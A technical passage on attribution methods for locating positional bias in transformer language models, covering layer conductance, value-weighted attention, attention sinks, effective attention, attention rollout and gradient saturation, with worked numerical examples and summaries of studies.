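Conductance applies the same idea to a hidden layer. As the input moves away from the baseline, each entry $h_d$ of a hidden state moves as well. Its conductance adds up the effect of that movement on the output. For one position $s$ at layer $\ell$, whose hidden state has $D$ entries, this gives

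$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues first calculated conductance separately for each input and then added the results, which was slow on large networks. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the sum over inputs drops out. Conductance is just integrated gradients applied to the path that the hidden layer follows, so standard software can compute it in small steps:

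1. Replace all input embeddings with zeros to get the baseline.
2. Move from the baseline to the actual embeddings in $n$ equal steps.
3. At each step, record the hidden states at the chosen layer and the gradient of the next-token logit with respect to them.
4. Multiply each gradient entry by the change in the hidden state since the previous step.
5. Add up the products over all steps and over all entries of each position's hidden state.
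6. Check that the scores of all positions add up to the logit for the actual input minus the logit for the baseline.

The *Layer Attribution* documentation for Captum, a widely used software library, describes a ready-made function for this. The function returns one value for each entry of the layer's output, so the user has to add up the values for each position.

An example simplified from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows what the gradient at the actual input can miss. Suppose a hidden value $y$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the actual input, and the output equals $y$ up to a maximum of 1. At the actual input, the gradient is 0 because a small change in $y$ no longer affects the output. But the output rises by 1 along the path as $y$ goes from 0 to 1, so the conductance is 1. With the gradient taken at the end of each step, the estimate is 0.8 with five steps and 0.96 with 25. The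 completeness check in step 6 detects this error and shows when to use more steps.

Unlike gradient norms, conductances can be negative, because a position can lower the logit. Conductances of 3, 1 and −2 add up to 2, so dividing by the total gives shares of 150%, 50% and −100%. Local shares calculated from conductance are therefore easy to interpret only when the negative conductances are small.

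*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) uses layer conductance to measure how positional preferences change with depth. The paper tests GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 on two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts. The largest model has 8 billion parameters.

They moved a window of ten words through each text, one word at a time, and had the model predict what came next. For each window, they scaled the conductances to sum to 1 and added up the scores of tokens in the same word. They left out words near the ends of the text so that every remaining word appeared once in each of the ten positions, which means a difference between positions can't come from the words in them. The profiles indeed stayed almost the same when they shuffled the words of one story.

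The recency score is the last two words' share of the total sensitivity, which would be 0.2 if all ten words counted equally. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 in early layers and rose steadily with depth in all four models, until the last token accounted for nearly all the sensitivity in the final layer. The first two words' share was highest in early layers, exceeding 0.25 in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo, and later settled at a lower level. In Phi-2, it was low throughout.

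Rahimi and colleagues also found that function words, such as "the" and "of", had higher recency scores than content words, such as nouns and verbs, over most of the model's depth. Content words had higher scores at the start of the window. This suggests that function words influence the prediction mainly when they come right before it, while content words can still influence it from further back. The trends across depth held with 50-word windows in two of the texts, where positions in the middle also had especially low scores.

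### Why distant influence and recency can both grow with depth

Using Hidden Token Attribution, Brunner and colleagues found that distant tokens become more influential in later layers. Rahimi and colleagues used layer conductance and found that later layers rely more on recent positions. These findings need not conflict, because the methods cover different parts of the model. Hidden Token Attribution covers the layers between the input and a hidden state, while layer conductance covers those between a hidden state and the output. For deeper hidden states, the first method therefore covers more layers and the second covers fewer.

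A toy causal model can show both trends. It has three layers, and each layer replaces every hidden state with the average of that state and the one to its left. The prediction comes from the last position after the third layer.

| Hidden states | Last position's sensitivity to inputs two or more positions back | Prediction's sensitivity to the last two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0% | 50% |
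| After layer 1 | 0% | 75% |
| After layer 2 | 25% | 100% |
| After layer 3 | 50% | 100% |

After layer 2, for instance, the last hidden state combines the last three inputs with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so a quarter of its sensitivity is to the input two positions back. The one remaining layer averages the last two hidden states, so the prediction depends only on those two states at layer 2. Information from earlier inputs has already moved into these final positions, where conductance counts it as recent.

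Conductance scores the positions at a layer, and by that layer a position may hold information from other words. If a middle layer has copied the plural from "keys" to the position of "cabinet", conductance attributes the choice of "are" to "cabinet", even though the choice still depends on the word "keys".

At the final layer, full recency follows from the architecture. The model calculates the next-token logits from the last position's hidden state alone, so the gradient at every other position is exactly zero. Any standard causal language model would give the same result, even before training.

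The rise before the final layer is more informative, because the last layer's attention can still reach every position. A model could leave information at distant positions and collect it only in that layer, which would keep recency low until then. The gradual rise indicates that these four models move information towards the end of the text over many layers.

To show which words a prediction relies on, the derivative should be taken with respect to the input embeddings. In the conductance results, the figures closest to this measure come from the earliest layers, where the last two words held 30–40% of the total. The near-100% figure from the last layer would greatly overstate how much these models rely on nearby words.

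## From attention weights to influence across layers

Attention weights take much less computation to collect than gradients through the whole model, because the model already computes them in its forward pass. But they don't account for the value vectors that a head averages, and above the first layer they link hidden states that already combine information from several tokens. Correcting for either problem can considerably change the estimate of how much the model relies on nearby tokens.

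### The size and direction of value vectors

A token with a large attention weight and a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector it adds:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2, twice as long as the contribution from a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives this example after finding that tokens that receive little attention in GPT-2 can have very long value vectors.

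Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, so for many tokens the weight is a fair guide to the contribution. The main exceptions were BERT's special tokens and punctuation. For the separator token, which marks the end of each passage, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, meaning its vector tended to be shorter when it received more attention. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

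Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, but the attention weights showed almost no such pattern. A local share based on weights alone will therefore tend to be too high when the nearby tokens are mostly common words like "the" and "of".

Lengths don't show whether vectors cancel each other. Suppose three tokens add (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is (2, 1). By length, their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, although the second token only undoes part of what the first one added. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that takes direction into account. A token's score is how much the sum of the output's absolute entries would fall without that token. The sum here is 3, and it would be 2 without the first or third token and 4 without the second. The paper sets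 negative scores to zero, so the shares become 50%, 0% and 50%. The drawback is that the second token gets no share even though removing it would change the output.

For a particular prediction, only the part of each token's vector that changes the logit matters. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* multiplies each token's vector by the output matrix column for the predicted word. If the logit in the example depended only on the second entry, the third token would account for the entire logit.

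### Attention sinks

In BERT, the separator often acts as an attention sink, receiving heavy attention regardless of the text. In causal models, the first token usually does. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect, which makes the attention a "no-op". The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support this. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. If most of the weight falls on very short vectors, the output is small, and the residual connection passes the hidden state on almost unchanged.

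Sinks can greatly lower a locality score. Suppose that at the last position of a 100-token text, a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token, 30% to the five nearest tokens and 10% to the other 94. The attention-bias score is then 0.30 × 100 / 5 = 6. If we remove the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the local share rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and the score to 0.75 × 99 / 5 = 14.9. We can also keep the first token and multiply each weight by the length of its token's value vector. The table assumes that the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others.

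| Treatment of the first token | Local share | Attention-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted like any other token | 30% | 6.0 |
| Weighted by the length of its value vector | 65% | 13.0 |
| Removed, with the other weights rescaled | 75% | 14.9 |

Removing the sink shows where the head gets its information, but not how much it collects. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the first token, 0.75% to the five nearest and 0.25% to the rest also scores 14.9 after the removal, although it passes on hardly any information. It is therefore best to report the sink's weight next to the corrected score.

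An attention sink can also raise the local share when it is inside the window. The first token is inside the window for tokens near the start of a text, and in BERT a separator is inside the window for the words next to it.

Even a sink whose value vector is zero affects the output, because it takes weight away from the other tokens. In the example, excluding it from the softmax would make the other weights, and therefore the output, 2.5 times as large. Measures based on contributions miss this effect. Gradients include it through the sink's key, which affects the attention weights, but they can also concentrate on certain positions regardless of content.

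### Different weights with the same output

Two sets of attention weights can have very different local shares and still produce the same output. Consider a head whose values are single numbers, and three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3. If the last two tokens count as nearby, three possible sets of weights give these results:

| Weights | Output | Local share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 2 | 80% |
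| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 2 | 51% |

Later layers receive only the output, so they would behave identically in all three cases. Brunner and colleagues proved that alternative weights exist whenever the text is longer than the head dimension, which is the number of entries in a value vector. If the alternatives must also be valid attention weights, the text has to be at least two tokens longer. The proof has five steps:

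1. Put the vectors $f(x_j)$ into a matrix $F$ with one row per token. If $a$ is the row of attention weights at one position, the head's output there is $aF$.
2. Each row of $F$ comes from a value vector with $d_v$ entries, so at most $d_v$ rows can be linearly independent.
3. In a text of $n > d_v$ tokens, there are therefore at least $n - d_v$ independent directions $\tilde a$ for which $\tilde a F = 0$. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged.
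4. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of $\tilde a$ must sum to zero. This leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ directions.
5. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive.

BERT's head dimension is 64. With 128 tokens, a head's attention weights could change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting its output. This number grows with the length of the text.

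The model computes one definite set of weights for each input, and these show which keys matched the query. The proof doesn't affect that use of attention scores. But it does mean that the information a head passes on doesn't determine its local share, so the share alone can't establish what later layers rely on.

How much the weights can vary depends on the head. If a head puts virtually all its weight on one token, a clearly different set of weights can give the same output only if that token's vector is close to a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. The middle token in the example meets this condition, but it is much harder to meet when the vectors have 64 entries instead of one. Heads that attend almost entirely to the previous token are therefore probably less affected than heads with widely spread attention.

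### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues' remedy is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each row of weights into a part $a^{\parallel}$ that lies in the directions from step 3 and a part $a^{\perp}$ at right angles to them. The first part cancels out:

$$aF = (a^{\parallel} + a^{\perp})F = a^{\perp}F$$

They call $a^{\perp}$ the effective attention. In the three-token example, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention, $(0.14, 0.29, 0.43)$.

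In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compute effective attention using a singular value decomposition of the head's value matrix. The decomposition identifies the directions in the attention weights that have no effect on the head's output, and subtracting the projection of the weights onto those directions leaves the effective attention. The base version of BERT needs 144 decompositions per input, one for each head, so Sun and Marasović recommend using a subset of the data when speed matters.

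Brunner and colleagues found that effective and ordinary attention in BERT were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew longer. The peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared when they measured effective attention. A token whose value vector is zero always has zero effective attention, because its weight does not affect the output.

The consequences for locality are less clear. Sun and Marasović used an image classifier to sort BERT's attention maps by their visual pattern on five language tasks. A diagonal means attention to neighbouring tokens, and a vertical stripe usually means attention to a special token. With effective attention, the proportion of purely diagonal maps rose in every task, for example from 10.2% to 17.4% in paraphrase detection.

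But the proportion of maps with both a diagonal and a stripe fell from 14.9% to 3.6%, so the proportion with any diagonal fell from 25.1% to 21.0%. Some of the "new" diagonal maps may be old ones that lost their stripe. Maps with any diagonal became less common in three of the five tasks and more common in the other two. Two of the three tasks with a decrease have identical published figures for ordinary attention, which suggests an error in at least one set.

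Effective attention can't generally be turned into a local share either, because its weights needn't sum to 1 and can be negative or larger than 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that this makes them hard to interpret. In the three-token example, the effective weights sum to 0.86, and if the first token's value were −1 instead of 1, its effective weight would be negative. Brunner and colleagues considered restricting the weights to valid probabilities, but the weights would then again include a part that has no effect on the output.

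Effective attention also doesn't show which token the head selected. It is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives the same output, so it depends only on the output and the value vectors. In the example, it gives the third token the largest weight even if the head gave 98% to the second.

The two corrections give different results for the token at the start of BERT's input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributed little, while Sun and Marasović found that its effective attention was about as high as its ordinary attention. For a locality score, weighting by vector length is usually more practical because it takes less computation and its results are never negative, so they can be converted into shares.

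### How far local layers can reach

Suppose every head can attend only to the query position and the two tokens on either side of it. In "The keys to the cabinet", the word "keys" is three positions before "cabinet", so no head at "cabinet" can attend to it. But information from "keys" can reach "to" in the first layer and then "cabinet" in the second. Each layer extends the reach by two positions, so after 12 layers the theoretical receptive field, the range from which information can come, extends up to 24 tokens on either side.

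The range doesn't measure how much information arrives from each distance. If all 12 layers average evenly over the five positions in the window, with no residual connections, a token 24 positions away gets a weight of $1/5^{12}$, or about four billionths. Around 97% of the weight lies within ten tokens of the current position, but only about 39% lies within the original five-token window, even though every layer has a local share of 100%.

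Trained models show a similar widening. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traced the strongest activations of randomly chosen feed-forward units in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 back to the input tokens. It held the attention weights fixed, so the calculation followed information only through the value vectors. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and less and less after that. The calculation left out the token that marks the beginning of the text, so an attention sink there can't account for the result.

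### Attention rollout

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches a given position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. They multiply the weights along every route through the layers and add up the routes that start at the same input token. Matrix multiplication does this automatically:

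1. In each layer $t$, average the attention matrices of all heads to get $A_t$.
2. Mix in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, which keeps each position's own information: $R_t = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A_t$.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers: $P = R_L \cdots R_2 R_1$. Row $i$ of $P$ gives the share of each input token at position $i$.

Take three tokens and two layers with causal attention, where every position attends evenly to all the tokens it can see. The attention matrix is the same in both layers:

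$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of the product depends heavily on how much weight the calculation gives to attention relative to the residual connection:

| Weight on attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 1/10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

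Without residual connections, the first token's 0.61 comes from three routes. Its information can move directly to position 3 in the second layer (1/3), go through position 2 (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6), or reach position 3 in the first layer and stay there (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). The last two tokens hold 39% of the total without residual connections, 68% when attention and the residual connection are weighted equally, and 93% when attention gets 1/10 of the weight and the residual connection gets 9/10. The attention matrix is the same in all three cases, so the rollout's local share depends as much on the weight assumed for the residual connection as on the attention weights.

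Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for attention weights alone and 0.71 for rollout. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46 and 0.54, respectively.

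The improvement didn't carry over to a larger model. In a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, the last layer's correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout. Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens when a model has one, as it does in the three-token example.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it also ignores the size and direction of value vectors. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* replaces the weights with contributions that account for these vectors, then combines those contributions with each hidden state's effect on the predicted word's logit. In the paper's illustration, two hidden states add 10 and 4 to the logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so its contribution to the logit is 10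 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

A simpler version of the method credits each hidden state's whole effect to the word at its own position. On most grammatical tests, it identified the relevant word about as well as the full method, which traces the information back to the input. The tracing helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction, especially for subject-verb agreement.

### Collapse onto the first token

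Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that if rollout leaves out residual connections, the first token eventually receives all the weight. For every position $i$ in a causal model,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(A^{(t)}\cdots A^{(1)}A^{(0)}\big)_{i1} = 1$$

The first position can attend only to itself, so it always keeps its own information. In each layer, every other position attends to the first with at least some small weight $\varepsilon$. Weight therefore keeps moving to the first token and never moves back. In the three-token example, the first token's share rises from 0.61 after two layers to 0.998 after ten.

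The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size, which stops the softmax from producing weights arbitrarily close to zero. It also assumes that the products of the value matrices stay bounded, so the hidden states don't grow without limit. The network has one head per layer and no residual connections, feed-forward networks or layer normalisation. Since $\varepsilon$ can be extremely small, the theorem doesn't show that a model with a few dozen layers must be close to collapse.

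A sliding window slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If all positions can attend to the first $K$ tokens, the weight collapses onto those $K$ tokens instead. Wu and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, which appear on the first token in ordinary causal models and on all $K$ tokens in models with such a prefix. They observed the same pattern in small networks trained on data with no position preference. The theorem makes this connection plausible but doesn't prove it, because the theorem describes the product of many layers, while a sink appears within a single layer.

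Wu and colleagues also calculated what happens with a distance penalty like ALiBi's. With a slope of $m$ and $t$ further layers after the first, the combined weight is highest at a distance of about

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With 12 layers and a slope of 1/2, influence peaks about 17 tokens back. A head without any content preference would give the most weight to the current token in every layer, but small steps back add up across layers. In a model with residual connections, the peak would be closer.

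### Estimating the strength of the residual connection

Herasimchyk and colleagues replied to this result in 2026. They point out that large trained models don't show the predicted collapse, a gap that Wu and colleagues had themselves described as an open problem. Their solution is to estimate the weight of attention in each layer, $\lambda_t$, instead of fixing it at 1 or 1/2:

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

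If $x$ stands for the hidden states before the attention block and $u$ for the update that attention adds to them, the estimate is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert x+u\rVert + \lVert u\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\,\lVert x+u\rVert}$$

Suppose $x$ has length 10 and $u$ has length 2. If they are at right angles, their sum has length 10.2 and $\lambda_t$ is 0.11. If they point in the same direction, $\lambda_t$ is 0.17, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 0. Giving the residual connection a weight of one half would greatly exaggerate the role of attention in such a layer.

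In their version of the theorem, adding layers makes the rollout collapse onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ grows without limit, but not if the sum stays finite. Any fixed positive value, including 1/2, therefore leads to collapse. In the three-token example, half-weight residual connections only delay collapse, with the first token at 0.90 after ten layers. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how close it is to collapse. The measured values of $\lambda_t$ are more informative.

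In a model of finite depth, the causal mask shifts weight towards the start of the text, while strong residual connections and distance penalties shift it towards the end. Together, these effects can produce a U-shaped profile, with the least weight in the middle. The last two rows of the three-token table have this shape.

### How well rollout matches measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the three kinds of rollout with the measured influence of input tokens in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They tested each model on 256-token passages from three text collections. For models with ALiBi, they built the rollout from the causal mask and the distance penalties, without the model's actual attention weights. For models with rotary encoding, they used the direction-sensitive contribution score, averaged over many texts.

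They measured influence mainly with gradients. For each passage, they computed the gradient of the probability of the model's predicted next token with respect to each input embedding, then took its norm. They averaged these norms over all passages before normalising them to sum to 1, so passages with large gradients counted more.

As a check, they also ran a blank-out test on all ten models with one of the text collections. They set one input embedding at a time to zero, kept the positions and the mask unchanged, and recorded the absolute change in the logit of the originally predicted token.

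The distance between two profiles is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length:

| Weight on attention | Mean distance to gradients (30 settings) | Mean distance to blank-out (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Estimated for each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The estimated weights gave the closest match to gradients in all 30 settings. Gradients and blank-out agreed fairly well, with an average distance of 0.06 (range 0.03 to 0.10). The match between rollout and gradients is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to gradients.

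These distances are still large for questions about nearby tokens, though. In a 256-token text, 0.09 corresponds to about 23 tokens and 0.06 to about 15. A rollout with that much error could give a badly wrong estimate of the share of a five-token window. The comparison also uses profiles averaged over many texts, so gradients and blank-out could agree on the tenth-last position's average influence and still disagree about which words matter in a particular text.

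The advantage of the estimated weights was sometimes small in longer texts. With 2,048 tokens, their distance to the gradient profile ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. Half-weight residual connections did almost as well in three of the ALiBi models, and in one of these their distance was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for the estimated weights. The results also depend on the formula for $\lambda_t$. A simpler estimate, which divides the length of the attention update by the combined lengths of the update and the hidden state, gave a mean distance of 0.24 on one text collection, compared with 0.10 for the main formula. The simpler estimate did better than the main formula in three of the five ALiBi models, but worse in all the models with rotary encoding.

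The researchers also tested whether rollout could predict how changing a model would affect its gradient shares. They multiplied the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and measured the gradient shares of the first 26 and last 26 tokens. Rollout correctly predicted whether the share would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

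The rollout was much less accurate about the size of the changes. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, it predicted that weakening attention by 20% would raise the share of the last 26 tokens by 8.4 percentage points, but the measured increase was 2.3. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute such gaps to effects the rollout leaves out. It keeps the original attention patterns, whereas in the real model, changing one layer's output also changes what later layers attend to.

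## Checking gradient readings for saturation and built-in position preference

Herasimchyk and colleagues judged attention rollout by how closely it matched gradients, so their comparison is only as reliable as the gradients. A gradient can be close to zero for a word that determines the answer, and it can favour certain positions even in an untrained model.

### Saturation

Suppose a text contains two cues that the next verb is plural, a near cue $n$ and a far cue $f$. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the model's probability for "are" is

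$$p = \sigma(6n + 6f - 3), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With "is" as the only alternative, the number in brackets is the difference between the two words' logits. The derivative of $p$ with respect to either cue is $6p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1.

| Cues present | Probability of "are" | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the logit difference |
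|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9999 | 0.0007 | 6 |
| One | 0.953 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.27 | 6 |

Removing one cue lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.953, and removing both lowers it to 0.047. With both cues present, the gradient for each cue is only about 0.0007, which suggests that neither matters much. The first fall is 64 times as large as the gradients predict, and the second is more than 600 times as large.

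Differentiating the logit difference fixes this, because its gradient is 6 in every row. It doesn't help to differentiate the loss, whose gradient is also about 0.0007 when both cues are present.

This kind of saturation doesn't change the local share for a single prediction. The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies every token's gradient equally, so the near cue's share stays at 50% in each row. But saturation does distort averages of raw gradients across predictions, such as Herasimchyk and colleagues' profiles. A prediction with one cue counts 366 times as much as one with both, so these averages mainly describe predictions the model was unsure about.

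Saturation inside the model can distort the local share itself. Suppose the near cue passes through a unit whose output is $2n$ up to a maximum of 1. The logit difference is then $6\min(2n, 1) + 6f - 3$. With both cues present, a small change in $n$ has no effect, so the near cue's gradient is 0 and the far cue's is 6. The local share is 0%, although removing either cue would lower the logit difference by the same amount.

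*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that a unit can carry meaningful information while its gradient is zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the same problem in recurrent networks, whose memory units use functions that flatten out at both ends. When an attention softmax saturates, the gradient through the keys likewise almost vanishes, even if those keys are the reason the head attends to a token.

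Thresholds can instead make gradient readings jump. The 2017 paper gives the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input exceeds 10 and the input minus 10 after that. Its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Some methods estimate a contribution by multiplying the gradient by the input, and that estimate jumps from 0 to just over 10 even though the output has barely changed.

### Redundant cues

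Integrated gradients, which follow the output from a baseline to the actual input, handle both kinds of saturation. In the original example, going from no cues to two raises the probability by 0.952. The cues play identical roles, so each receives half, or 0.476. In the example with the saturated unit, the logit difference rises by 12 and each cue receives 6, which restores the local share to 50%.

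But 0.476 is about ten times the effect of removing one cue while the other stays. Integrated gradients divide the joint effect between the two cues, while removing one cue measures only what it adds to the other. These amounts can differ greatly when the cues are redundant. If the logit difference were $12\min(n+f, 1) - 3$, either cue alone would produce the full logit difference. With both cues present, both gradients and the effect of removing either cue would be zero, although removing both would lower the logit difference by 12. Integrated gradients would again give each cue 6.

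The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline text lacks the near cue but keeps the far one, the far cue doesn't change along the path, so its attribution is zero. The near cue receives the entire rise of 0.047, so the local share is 100% instead of 50%. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly warns that an input that scores highly with one baseline can be irrelevant with another.

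A vector of zeros is a common baseline, and Rahimi and colleagues used one for layer conductance. It removes every cue at once, but neither it nor most points on the path to the actual input correspond to any word. The model's behaviour at those points may have little to do with how it processes text. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline, such as the vectors of a neutral text of the same length, shows how much a local share depends on the choice of baseline.

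### Lost signs and changes that no word can make

A gradient norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. Suppose a near word raises the logit difference by 6 and a far word lowers it by 6. Both have a gradient norm of 6, so the local share is 50%, the same as if both words raised the logit difference.

Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the token's vector and summing the products gives a signed linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the vector became zero. In the example, the estimates are 6 and −6, which can't be turned into shares because they sum to zero. Supporting and opposing contributions therefore need separate totals.

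The gradient norm also measures sensitivity in the steepest direction, even if no replacement word would change the vector that way. Suppose the gradient is (4, 0) for a near word and (0, 1) for a far one, so the near word accounts for 80% of the total norm. If the only plausible replacement for each word changes its vector by (0, 1), the estimated effect is 0 for the near word and 1 for the far word.

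### Models trained on random labels

Attribution methods, which score how much each input token matters, can be tested on data known to contain no signal. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third put a fixed set of punctuation marks in random orders. Nothing in the text could predict the label, so no position should have scored higher than another.

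BERT and the newer ModernBERT were trained on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, with ten random seeds per model. The classifiers performed at chance level, with F1 scores (a common measure of classification accuracy) between 0.33 and 0.55. Six attribution methods then identified the most important token in each of 1,000 test inputs.

Kamp and colleagues pooled the picks from all ten seeds and compared their positions with an even spread. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 if every position comes first equally often. With the base-2 logarithms that its range of 0 to 1 implies, a method that always picked the same one of the 20 positions would score 0.92. The full stops and commas gave these results:

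| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |

LIME and Partition SHAP estimate importance by altering parts of the input instead of taking gradients. Every method spread importance unevenly across positions, plain gradients most of all. In ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first token, while BERT's attributions tended to favour the end of the input, so the direction of the preference differed between the models. The preference also depended on the data. On the reordered punctuation marks, ModernBERT scored at most 0.10 with any method, while plain gradients in BERT scored 0.44.

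The methods were applied to the same trained models, so training can't explain why ModernBERT scored 0.66 with plain gradients and 0.07 with LIME. Either the methods measure different properties of the model or some of them introduce errors. Kamp and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that in all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that disagreed most with the others was also the furthest from an even spread. But this pattern is partly arithmetic, because if five methods are fairly even and one is not, the uneven one will be far from both the others and an even spread.

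Random labels also don't guarantee that a model treats all positions alike. Its earlier training on ordinary text or its random starting values may still make its output more sensitive to some positions. Kamp and colleagues found evidence of this in every combination of model, method and dataset, where profiles from different seeds differed more than random picks would (p < 0.05). Part of each profile therefore comes from the individual trained model rather than the method.

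Picking the most important token always gives an answer, even when the output hardly responds to any token. Local shares have the same weakness, because shares add up to 1 however small the gradients are. Reporting the raw gradient sizes alongside the shares shows when this happens.

Kamp and colleagues also measured how the probability of the correct label changed when they removed either the top token or all the other tokens. On the punctuation marks, the average changes were between −0.07 and 0.01. These averages can't show whether the models responded to individual tokens. With random labels, a removal that makes one class more likely raises the probability of the correct label for about half of the inputs and lowers it for the rest, so real effects cancel out in the average.

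A follow-up gave the classifiers a learnable task, recognising sentences about cause and effect, and both models scored above 0.98. Each text contained three sentences of the same kind, and the dataset included all six orders of each set, so the sentence with the strongest cue should supply the top token equally often from each position. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's attributions differed from an even spread by 0.01 to 0.03 on texts without causal statements, and by 0.01 (LIME) to 0.11 (Partition SHAP) on causal texts.

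The smaller distances suggest that attributions are more trustworthy when a model has real cues to use. But three sentence positions are a much coarser scale than 20 token positions, and even a method that always chose the same sentence would score only 0.68. Switching to another attribution method doesn't fully solve the problem. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared several methods on Llama and Mistral models, and none was consistently best at finding the words that are enough to preserve a prediction.

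### Untrained models

Running the same measurement on a model with random weights shows which positions the architecture favours before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) did this for a 24-layer Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, measuring how sensitive the last position's final hidden state was to each position in a 2,048-token text. Sensitivity was high at the start of the text and at the last token, and low in between. GPT-2 had a similar profile. Removing Qwen2's rotary position encoding hardly changed how the positions ranked by sensitivity (rank correlation 0.99).

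In an untrained model, queries and keys have no systematic relationship, so each position attends about evenly to all the tokens it can see. The three-token rollout example used the same attention pattern. Chowdhury derives the resulting profile for a long text. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, $H$ the number of layers and $\alpha$ the weight of attention relative to the residual connection. For every token except the last, the share of the total is roughly $\rho(x)$ divided by the number of tokens, where

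$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r (1-\alpha)^{H-r}\, \frac{(\ln \frac{1}{x})^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$
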